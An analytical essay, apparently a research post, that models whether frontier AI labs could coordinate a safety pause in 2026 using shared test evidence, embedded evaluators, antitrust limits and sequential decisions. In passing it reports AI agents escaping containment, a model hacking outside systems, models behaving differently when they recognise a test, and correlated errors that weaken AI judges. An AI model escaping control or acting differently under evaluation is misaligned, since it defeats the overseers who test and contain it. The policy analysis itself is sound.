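OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of the pledge. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

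Anthropic's terms look more generous, but the November assessment shows that a company can grant wide access and still withhold a lot. According to METR, Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information from that assessment, not just the predefined categories in the October announcement. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR had started the work two months before the announcement, which may explain why the redaction right was broader.

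An evaluator might help labs pause jointly by publishing whether each lab has an alarm, without the evidence behind it. A lab trying to work out whether it is pivotal needs to know only whether the others have an alarm. Rivals would learn little about how to train a better model, and each would know that the others had read the same statement.

METR is a natural candidate, since it now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. But it would have to decide that reporting an alarm was compatible with its promises of confidentiality, and both labs' terms would have to let it report quickly and in comparable form. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results difficult to compare, according to EconoTimes.

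### When labs agree because they make the same mistake

Labs use language models to help judge other models, for example by having them read thousands of records for signs of deception. If different labs' judging models make the same mistakes, the labs can end up with similar evidence without communicating.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to err together, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

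In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable. They did not test judgments about whether a training run is dangerous, which have no verified answers to check against. Errors in those judgments could be more or less correlated than the errors they measured.

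Suppose all four labs in the earlier example, where one run in three is dangerous, test a run and none gets an alarm. Each lab can take less reassurance from its rivals' results if their tests tend to make the same mistakes as its own.

| What the labs know | Chance that the run is dangerous |
|---|---|
| One lab has no alarm | 13.5% |
| Four labs have no alarm, independent evidence | 0.5% |
| Four labs have no alarm, same evidence half the time | 7.8% |

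Four clear results are strong evidence against the danger if the labs' evidence is independent. If the labs see the same evidence half the time, the danger is about 16 times as likely as in the independent case, because a single shared miss can produce all four results. Someone who knew only that the labs agreed couldn't tell these two cases apart.

Agreement between organizations is more convincing when they rely on different evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's own evidence for this inadequate. For example, the survey of staff who used the model was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence,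 including its own tests of the model. If METR had simply accepted the survey, its agreement would have been much weaker evidence that the risk was low.

The report also relied on evidence that Anthropic did not publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Another lab reading the February report could see that Anthropic was not alarmed, but couldn't easily check whether it would itself have been alarmed by the same results.

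### What 1,171 signatures reveal

The July 2026 staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, does not show that the labs had seen the same thing, even though its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They signed a request for tools to slow development in case slowing became necessary, which someone could reasonably sign even if their own tests had all come back clear.

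Speaking in a personal capacity, they also gave quite different reasons. Dawn Song of Meta cited tests showing that AI agents can find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, was shocked by the recent pace of progress. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race that no actor would leave unilaterally. They share a concern, but their comments don't suggest that they reached it from matching private evidence. The statement also doesn't show how many colleagues saw the same evidence and chose not to sign.

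The statement made the concern public. In the model, this raises the labs' shared starting estimate of the danger but does not change how similar their signals are.

A higher starting estimate makes little difference to a lab with an alarm. If the labs in the example thought that half of runs were dangerous instead of a third, an alarm would raise the estimate to 95 percent instead of 90. The lab would then need a 38 percent chance of being pivotal instead of 40. Its main doubt is whether its rivals would act on an alarm, so if the statement makes a pause more likely, it probably does so by reducing that doubt. The statement is only indirect evidence of what rivals would do, because it is a request addressed to the US government.

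### Where the model's information assumptions fail

The models of similar information mostly assume that the labs start with the same beliefs about the danger and that the accuracy of their tests is fixed. They also assume that nobody chooses or hides a signal, and that whoever sees the signal makes the decision. None of these assumptions is quite true of the labs. In the examples below, as before, a lab that holds back loses 36 percent of what a successful pause is worth.

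The lab leaders have long disagreed about the danger, which already breaks the assumption of a common prior. Experts can also read the same results differently. METR and Anthropic both had access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

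One skeptical lab can end a pause that needs all four. Suppose the labs see the same evidence half the time, and one of them initially thought that only 5 percent of runs were dangerous. An alarm raises its estimate to 49 percent, at which it would pause only if it had at least a 74 percent chance of being pivotal. Its chance is 67 percent, so it carries on. Any lab with an initial estimate below about 6 percent does the same. More similar evidence helps a little, but a lab that started below 3 percent would carry on even if all four labs always saw the same evidence.

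When a pause needs only three of the four labs, a known skeptic can help. If everyone knows that lab D will never stop, the other three know that all of them are needed, just as if they had been named as the three to pause. If the labs have similar evidence, this pause succeeds slightly more often than one in which four equally worried labs randomize. If their evidence is independent, the known skeptic lowers the success rate from 65 to 34 percent. And if the others aren't sure whether D is a skeptic or bluffing, they again have to guess whether all three of them are needed.

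The labs' tests change constantly, and their accuracy can fall as well as rise. Embedded evaluators should make tests more accurate, but also more similar if the same evaluator works at several labs. But METR lists among its recent work an article on how research-relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Apollo Research also names evaluation awareness as a limit on testing, since a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

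If tests get worse, a pause may be possible only when the labs' private information is similar. Suppose each lab's test catches half of dangerous runs instead of 70 percent, with the same rate of false alarms. A lab with an alarm will then support a pause only if it has at least about a 42 percent chance of being pivotal.

| Labs needed for the pause | Chance of being pivotal, independent evidence | Chance of being pivotal, same evidence half the time |
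|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.125 | **0.5625** |

If the labs' evidence is independent, no pause in which all four follow the same plan survives at any threshold, unless they randomize. If their evidence is similar, the four-lab pause survives, although it succeeds before only 28 percent of dangerous runs. Weaker tests therefore strengthen the prediction that similarity helps the hardest pause, and they reduce the harm similarity can do to the easier ones.

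A lab decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and the redactions show that it has reasons to hold some back. Once labs can publish alarms, others can also draw inferences when a lab doesn't publish one.

Suppose again that the labs' tests catch 70 percent of dangerous runs and that the labs see the same evidence half the time. Suppose also that their false alarms are independent and that a lab with an alarm publishes it half the time. One lab has an alarm and hears nothing from the other three. It knows they may have alarms they haven't published, but their silence is more likely if they have none. Its estimate of the danger therefore falls from 90 to 66 percent, and the chance that all three others have an alarm if the run is dangerous falls from 67 to 42 percent. A four-lab pause is no longer worth joining, even if the others would still act on their alarms.

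The silence makes the lab think it more likely that exactly two of the others have an alarm (28 percent instead of 22), so its own choice is more likely to decide whether a three-lab pause happens. But the silence also lowers its estimate of the danger, and this effect is stronger, so the lab has less reason to hold back than before. Partial secrecy therefore works against both kinds of pause here, although the theory suggests that less similar information should help the easier one.

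If labs never published alarms, rivals could infer nothing from a lab's silence, and the original predictions would hold again. In practice labs publish some of their evidence, which is a harder case because a rival can't tell what silence means.

At most labs, the people who review the test results can recommend a pause, but executives and boards decide. An embedded evaluator with the same access as a lab's risk team may learn what that team knows and still have little idea what the board will do.

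Earlier, when each rival independently acted on only four alarms in five, a lab's chance of being pivotal in a four-lab pause fell from 67 to 34 percent, too low to sustain the pause. The pause would survive if the boards' reluctance had a common cause. Suppose every board would listen to its safety team four times in five, and would refuse only when investors or the government were pressing the whole industry to go faster. A board willing to pause could then infer that the others were willing too, so its chance of being pivotal would stay at 67 percent. The pause would succeed before 38 percent of dangerous runs instead of 47.

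Similar pressures on boards can help a four-lab pause, much as similar evidence does. They hurt a three-lab pause compared with independent pressures, because if the boards were reluctant independently, each would have a reason to think its lab was needed. Almost all the documents about what the labs have in common concern their safety evidence, and very few show how their boards would respond to it.

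## How hard a joint pause was to reach in 2026

Similar private information helps a pause that needs every lab to join and can hinder one that needs only some of them. The labs never agreed on how many would have to join, but their statements and actions in 2026 narrow the range.

### Two proposals from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for every key developer to take part, which is the highest possible threshold for participation. No major lab stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded xAI, a rival lab, the same year. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones.

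Later that year, Alaga and Schuett proposed a standing arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related work and notify the other labs, which would pause too. The labs would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. In one version, a single auditor would test several labs' models.

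Such a notice would make one lab's private alarm known to all the labs. In the original four-lab example with independent tests, a lab without an alarm estimates the probability of danger at 13.5 percent. If it learns that at least one other lab has an alarm, its estimate rises to about 58 percent. That justifies joining a pause that needs all four labs, provided the others comply, because the loss from holding back is 36 percent of the benefit. But if the lab also learns that the other two tests were clear, its estimate falls to 21 percent and it should carry on. A notice without the full results would therefore lead to more pauses than sharing the full results would. Some would be needless, since at least one lab gets a false alarm in about 15 percent of safe runs. If a pause needed only three labs, any one of the four could still ignore the notice and leave the pause to the others.

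### What the labs said and did

OpenAI acted first and alone. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's escaped agents had shown how a misaligned group of agents could behave. He worried that a more capable group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedding evaluators at each lab, then having companies in democratic countries coordinate, and finally trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

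According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of these replies specified a training run, a date or a number of labs. Altman did match Anthropic's promise on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

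Eight days later OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), so it was still under way on September 29, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

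The accord covers safety controls, and none of its reported terms requires a slowdown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could make the labs' tests, and so their private evidence, more similar.

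On November 30, Amodei disclosed the delay to Anthropic's next model in his second essay. Lotz adds that the delay was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one, and that Anthropic was prepared to wait longer. The essay also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and pace frontier development. Under such a law, the labs would no longer decide for themselves whether to slow down, so what each lab believed about the others would matter much less.

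By early December, lab leaders had made many statements, and two labs had paused or delayed training on their own. There was no binding agreement to slow down, and no lab was known to have stopped because another had.

### The threshold depends on how long the pause lasts

Suppose the leading lab is about to build a certain dangerous system, and a pause succeeds if nobody builds that system before the pause ends. Every developer that could catch up during the pause then has to join. The next table uses invented gaps between developers. Lab A leads, and B is one month behind it, C two and D three. A fifth US lab is five months behind A, and the best Chinese developer is seven months behind.

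| Length of the pause | Developers that must join |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | A |
| 6 weeks | A and B |
| 10 weeks | A, B and C |
| 4 months | A, B, C and D |
| 6 months | All five US labs |
| 9 months | All five US labs and the Chinese developer |

The six-week pause needs only two labs, but they must be A and B, because neither C nor D can replace either of them. It is therefore not an easy pause in the theory's sense. Neither A nor B can free-ride, so similar information helps.

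An easy pause, in which some labs can leave the pausing to others, requires a different purpose, such as giving outside defenders extra time or persuading a government to act. Three labs out of four might be enough for either purpose.

OpenAI could carry out its pauses alone because they concerned its own models. Even this kind of pause isn't automatic. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If any leading lab could create the danger, a pause by one lab is enough only while it keeps its lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months. The relevant facts are whether the danger comes from one company's systems and how far behind its nearest rival is.

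A pause by **all the leading US labs** is closest to what Amodei proposed for the democracies. He wrote that the US lead over China limits how far the democracies can slow down, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. Within that limit, the pause needs to include every US lab that could catch up, and the theory predicts that similar evidence would help it.

The US lead may last longer than it appears to. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown confined to the US would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. If Chinese progress fell to 70 percent of its usual rate while the US labs paused, a seven-month lead would cover a ten-month pause. Anthropic argues that democracies also have a substantial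 lead in computing power. The most important unknown here is probably how fast Chinese labs would advance without American models to learn from.

A longer pause would also need Chinese developers. The US labs' information would be least similar to theirs, which is where similarity would help most. Suppose two Chinese developers join the four labs in the original example, and the pause needs all six. If the US labs see the same evidence half the time and the Chinese developers' tests are independent, a lab with an alarm would see a 33 percent chance that the other five have one too, below the 40 percent it needs. If all six saw the same evidence half the time, the chance would be 58 percent.

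Governments have taken a small step toward sharing evidence. In his second essay, Amodei praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A pause is much harder to agree on. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement with China. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

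### Competition law

Amodei asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that rival labs could coordinate a slower pace. Three days after his essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, as Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He objected that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

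By September 21, the four labs whose leaders had endorsed a slowdown were facing a lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that they coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs, AI users in Florida and California, allege that the labs restrained competition by *publicly* agreeing to pace the frontier. If courts accepted that argument, a chief executive who endorsed a rival's proposal would be taking a legal risk. Labs would probably say less in public, and each would know less about what the others intended.

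An exemption has little support among antitrust specialists either. Hardly any of the panel consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. They suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One contributor doubted that a court could weigh safety against a loss of competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defense that their ban on competitive bidding was necessary for public safety.

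Antitrust law makes it risky for labs to agree on a pause, but it doesn't stop any lab from pausing on its own. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of measures a lab would take whatever the others did, but being free to act alone doesn't help with a pause that is worthwhile only if everyone joins.

### Investors, lost ground and verification

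Investors make a pause harder, though they don't rule it out. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic disclosed its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, so at least one listed lab has been willing to tell shareholders about a delay.

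A six-week delay would erase half of a three-month lead. A lab that is already behind might mind the delay less, or it might fear falling too far behind to compete. If every rival also delays by six weeks, no lab in the group loses ground to another, and the remaining costs are mostly later revenue and idle computers. This is another reason for a lab to want its rivals to pause too, and it makes the US labs' problem look more like one of coordination.

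Each lab would still have to know that the others had stopped, since secret training can undo even a unanimous pause. A lab that hasn't started a pretraining run may look much the same from outside as one that is training in secret. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. But evaluators at the US labs couldn't check developers elsewhere, so they would be most useful for a pause within the American lead.

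The labs' safety policies also tie restraint to what rivals do. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, requires the company to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a lead over its rivals. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

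Clauses like these make sense for a lab that doesn't want to stop alone if that would achieve nothing. They also mean that one lab's decision to carry on can release the others from their commitments. A policy like Anthropic's produces a short pause by the leader, but a long pause needs commitments from the labs behind the leader, which such a policy doesn't require to delay.

### The charge of regulatory capture

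On September 12, Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competition. He wanted product liability, rather than an approval process, to keep AI companies in check (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In August he had argued that mandatory testing would create long queues and handicap the US against China. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", to which the columnist replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

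A lab that sincerely wants a pause may still refuse to slow down alone, because it would lose time and the danger would remain. Sacks's test therefore couldn't have distinguished a sincere lab from a self-interested one seeking regulatory capture.

Slowing down alone is some evidence against the charge, because a company gives something up by doing it. Anthropic did this when it delayed, though it also gained better security and alignment from the delay. Amodei also opposed using new safety rules to shield AI companies from lawsuits, a position that Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company looking for protection would normally want that shield. But audits and testing burden small companies more than large ones, so even rules that the labs sincerely want could protect them from smaller competitors.

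### The case that pausing is undesirable

Amodei's own objections to a full pause are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that delay postpones large benefits, and that careful developers can build AI safely. The benefits matter to him personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

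These objections concern the value of a pause, which the theory takes as given. If a pause would give the lead to a less careful developer, the 10 in the payoff table could become negative, and labs would then not join however similar their evidence was. In Amodei's view, a pause has positive value while the American lead lasts but may have negative value if it continues after that lead is gone.

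Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that good practice can make the risk very small. If that claim is wrong, a longer pause would be worth more than Amodei allows. The two agree that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Much of the disagreement over pausing is therefore about how safe careful development can be, and the labs' current test results can't settle that.

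### When labs can see each other stop

In the four-lab example, the labs choose at the same time and in secret. The real labs spoke publicly in 2026, one after another, which changes what a lab needs to infer from its own evidence.

Suppose labs A, B, C and D decide in that order. Each sees what the earlier labs did, and none can change its decision later. As in the example with weaker tests, each lab catches half of dangerous runs, and holding back lowers its payoff by 3.6 when success is worth 10.

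If the pause needs all four labs, lab A stops whenever it has an alarm. If lab B has no alarm, its own evidence would lead it to put the danger at 21 percent. But when B sees A stop, it infers that A has an alarm. With independent tests, B's estimate then rises to 77 percent, so it stops too, as do C and D. The pause therefore succeeds whenever A has an alarm, which is half the time, however similar the labs' evidence is.

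If three labs are enough for a pause, A might leave it to the others. If A holds back after an alarm, the pause succeeds even if B carries on, because C and D will complete it, and A expects a payoff of about 5.1. If A carries on instead, the pause succeeds only if B has an alarm too. When the labs' tests are independent, carrying on is worth 4.3 to A, so it holds back. When the labs have the same evidence half the time, B is more likely to share A's alarm, and carrying on is worth 6.5, so A does better to leave the pause to B.

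| How labs choose | Success before dangerous runs, independent evidence | Success before dangerous runs, same evidence half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three needed, all choose at once | No pause | No pause |
| Three needed, one after another | 75% | 50% |
| Four needed, all choose at once | No pause | 28% |
| Four needed, one after another | 50% | 50% |

(The rows in which all choose at once assume that the labs all follow the same plan and don't randomize.)

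A visible pause therefore serves much the same purpose as similar evidence did in a unanimous one, because the later labs no longer need to guess what A saw. But similarity still hinders the three-lab pause, because it gives the lab that could lead more reason to wait for the next lab. If the other labs copy A, one false alarm at A is also enough to stop all four, even if the other three have clear tests.

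This works only if the first lab's decision reveals its evidence. The endorsements of September 12 revealed little, because agreeing with an essay doesn't delay a training run. Each leader could also see what the earlier ones had said, so the endorsements should not count as independent judgments of the danger. Anthropic gave up more by delaying, but by Amodei's account the delay wasn't a response to an alarm. Rivals could learn more from it about Anthropic's willingness to wait than about its test results.

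OpenAI's pauses came closer to revealing an alarm, because at least the second followed a specific failure. But that failure was in OpenAI's own systems, so a rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI needed better containment, not that every lab needed to stop.

Pausing first may also bring benefits that the example leaves out. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies usually become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. If a pause also helped a lab recruit, that lab would lose less by pausing first, and others would have more reason to follow. Mowshowitz worries that this works well only if Anthropic stays near the front of the race, and that staying there speeds up everyone else.

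### Short steps and partial slowdowns

Labs will face the same decision again, so they can pause in stages. In the original four-lab example, the loss for a six-week pause is 3.6. If the labs divide the pause into three two-week steps, a lab that finds after the first step that the others haven't joined can resume training, having lost only 1.2.

To start a single six-week pause that needs all four labs, a lab needs a 40 percent chance of success, but it needs only about 18 percent if the pause is done in short steps. If the labs' evidence is independent, a lab with an alarm puts the chance that the other three have one too at 34 percent, which is enough to start a pause in steps but not a single six-week pause. For the steps to work, the labs would have to see within two weeks who had actually stopped. Short steps help less when a pause needs only three labs, because once all four have stopped,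 any one of them can resume and leave the other three to finish the pause.

Labs can also slow down without stopping, and similarity may then have no effect. Suppose each lab that slows down removes a quarter of the danger, whatever the others do. If the danger is real, this is worth 2.5 to every lab, including the one that slows down. A lab that puts the danger at 90 percent therefore expects to gain 2.25 from slowing down. If it gives up 3.6 by doing so, it carries on, even though all four labs would be better off if they all slowed down. If it gives up only 1.8, it slows down whatever it knows about the others. Amodei argued that a speed limit agreed with China would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" while potentially making AI much safer. If he is right about how little would be given up, the labs' beliefs about each other may matter less for slowing down than for pausing.

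### Nobody knows the threshold

The labs don't know how many of them must hold back for a pause to work. If they think every number is equally likely, the similarity of their private information doesn't affect their choices. Suppose one of four labs thinks the number needed is equally likely to be one, two, three or four. However many of the other three hold back, its own choice is decisive only if the number needed is exactly one more than that. It therefore has a 25 percent chance of being decisive, whatever it believes about the others' evidence. In the original example, the lab needs a 40 percent chance to hold back, so it continues.

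Suppose the labs are sure that at least three of them are needed, but not whether the fourth is. If their evidence is independent, a lab with an alarm is willing to hold back as long as it puts the chance that all four are needed below about 42 percent. If they have the same evidence half the time, the lab is willing to hold back only if it puts that chance above about 40 percent. So in this example, similar evidence can help even when labs think it a little less likely than not that all four are needed.
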